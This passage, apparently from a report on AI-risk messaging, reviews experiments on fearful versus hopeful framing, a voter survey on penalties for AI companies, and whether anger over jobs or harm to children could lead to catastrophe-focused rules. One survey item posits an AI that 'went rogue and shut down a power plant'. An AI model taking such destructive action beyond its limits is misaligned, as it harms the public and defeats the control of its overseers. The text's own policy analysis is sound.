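An older experiment also found that the most frightening message is not always the most useful. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes how researchers randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read either nothing about AI risk or one of three articles, one focused on the danger, one more hopeful, and one that mixed the two. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most, but the hopeful one increased support for regulation most, partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work. The frightening one had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A campaigner who wants a pause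 might therefore choose a different tone from one who wants regulation.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested candidates' positions on AI in the same survey as statements by public figures. They told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate had taken one of three positions, with both the party and the position chosen at random. Candidates gained support if they wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children. They generally lost it if they wanted to restrict state regulation or speed up permits for power plants that supply data centres. None of the candidates talked about catastrophe, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so would have won or lost votes.

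A separate survey question did include something close to it. Toscano and Stone described five kinds of harm and asked whether the company responsible should face major fines or penalties.

| What the AI did | Supported major penalties |
|---|---|
| Persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
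| Gave a student incorrect help with studying | 43% |

Voters were as willing to punish a company for a rogue AI as for a teenager's death, although few of them can have known anyone affected by a rogue AI. But they were told to assume that the harm had happened, so they did not have to judge how likely it was or how much attention it deserved beforehand. Warnings about the future depend on both judgements.

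Other researchers ran a trial with three video conditions in June 2026. Its registration, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), lists outcomes such as expectations about jobs and support for redistribution and AI regulation, but nothing about catastrophe. To compare the three openings fairly, researchers would need to give them the same length, speaker and final request, assign them at random, and count how many people contacted a representative within a month. They should also test several wordings of each opening, so that one clumsy sentence doesn't decide the result.

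### Whether worry about jobs leads to rules on catastrophe

Even if talking about jobs is the best way to get people's attention, they may then demand help with jobs. A government could respond with retraining and unemployment insurance while companies continue to build systems that nobody knows how to control.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will produce rules that also guard against catastrophe. A parent outraged by a suicide linked to a chatbot might demand that companies test their systems before release, let independent auditors inspect them and accept liability for harm. A regulator able to enforce those rules could later apply them to a system that might help someone make a pathogen. They compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". But they admit that politicians might stop at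 age limits for chatbots, and that the industry might portray the anger as a moral panic and organise against it.

Their hope is more plausible for children than for jobs. Testing and liability are natural responses to a dangerous product, whereas the natural response to unemployment is money or work. A campaign about jobs can lead to promises like those in a script that Blue Rose Research offered Democrats in March 2026: a new job for anyone who loses one to AI, protection for incomes up to $250,000, and guaranteed health care and housing, all at the expense of corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. Nothing in the script would make AI safer. If the government came to rely on taxes on AI profits to keep those promises, it would even have a reason to want the industry to grow.

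This approach seems to win votes. Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than a thousand videos and found that those with populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses the firm of forcing respondents into false choices, such as between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while they eliminate jobs. That complaint is reasonable for the firm's poll questions but does not apply to the video experiments. The experiments measured support for a party, which is a more important limitation for AI safety campaigners.

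The New York canvasser thought that a serious movement to halt AI completely would divide people who fear for their jobs from people who fear extinction. Both groups can support slower development and more oversight. But the canvasser believed that by 2026 a complete halt would cause a recession, and workers who had joined the coalition to protect their wages might well leave it.

Personal stories can also distract people from policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments with an AI tool that helps people imagine how a distant policy risk would affect them. In one experiment, 13% of the responses about how the exercise had failed were complaints that it focused on a personal predicament instead of the policy. That experiment was about science funding, not AI risk, but a story about one child and one chatbot could have a similar effect. Listeners may conclude that the parents should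 have been more careful, or that one company should fix its product.

But people may support some safety rules without believing in a catastrophe. In its first round, Engagious found that participants backed all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to the general idea of more regulation. To get rules like these, campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. They probably would need to do so to get a law that stopped companies from building more powerful systems, because the harm that chatbots do to teenagers would hardly justify such a law.

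Some listeners do not separate concern for children from existential risk as neatly as the message tests did. Trippenbach and colleagues put the two in separate categories, with children near the top of their ranking and existential risk at the bottom. For one parent, they were the same subject. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Molly Kinder had just dropped her children off at elementary school when she saw posts by AI insiders saying that the technology could cause human extinction, and she stopped abruptly a block from the school.
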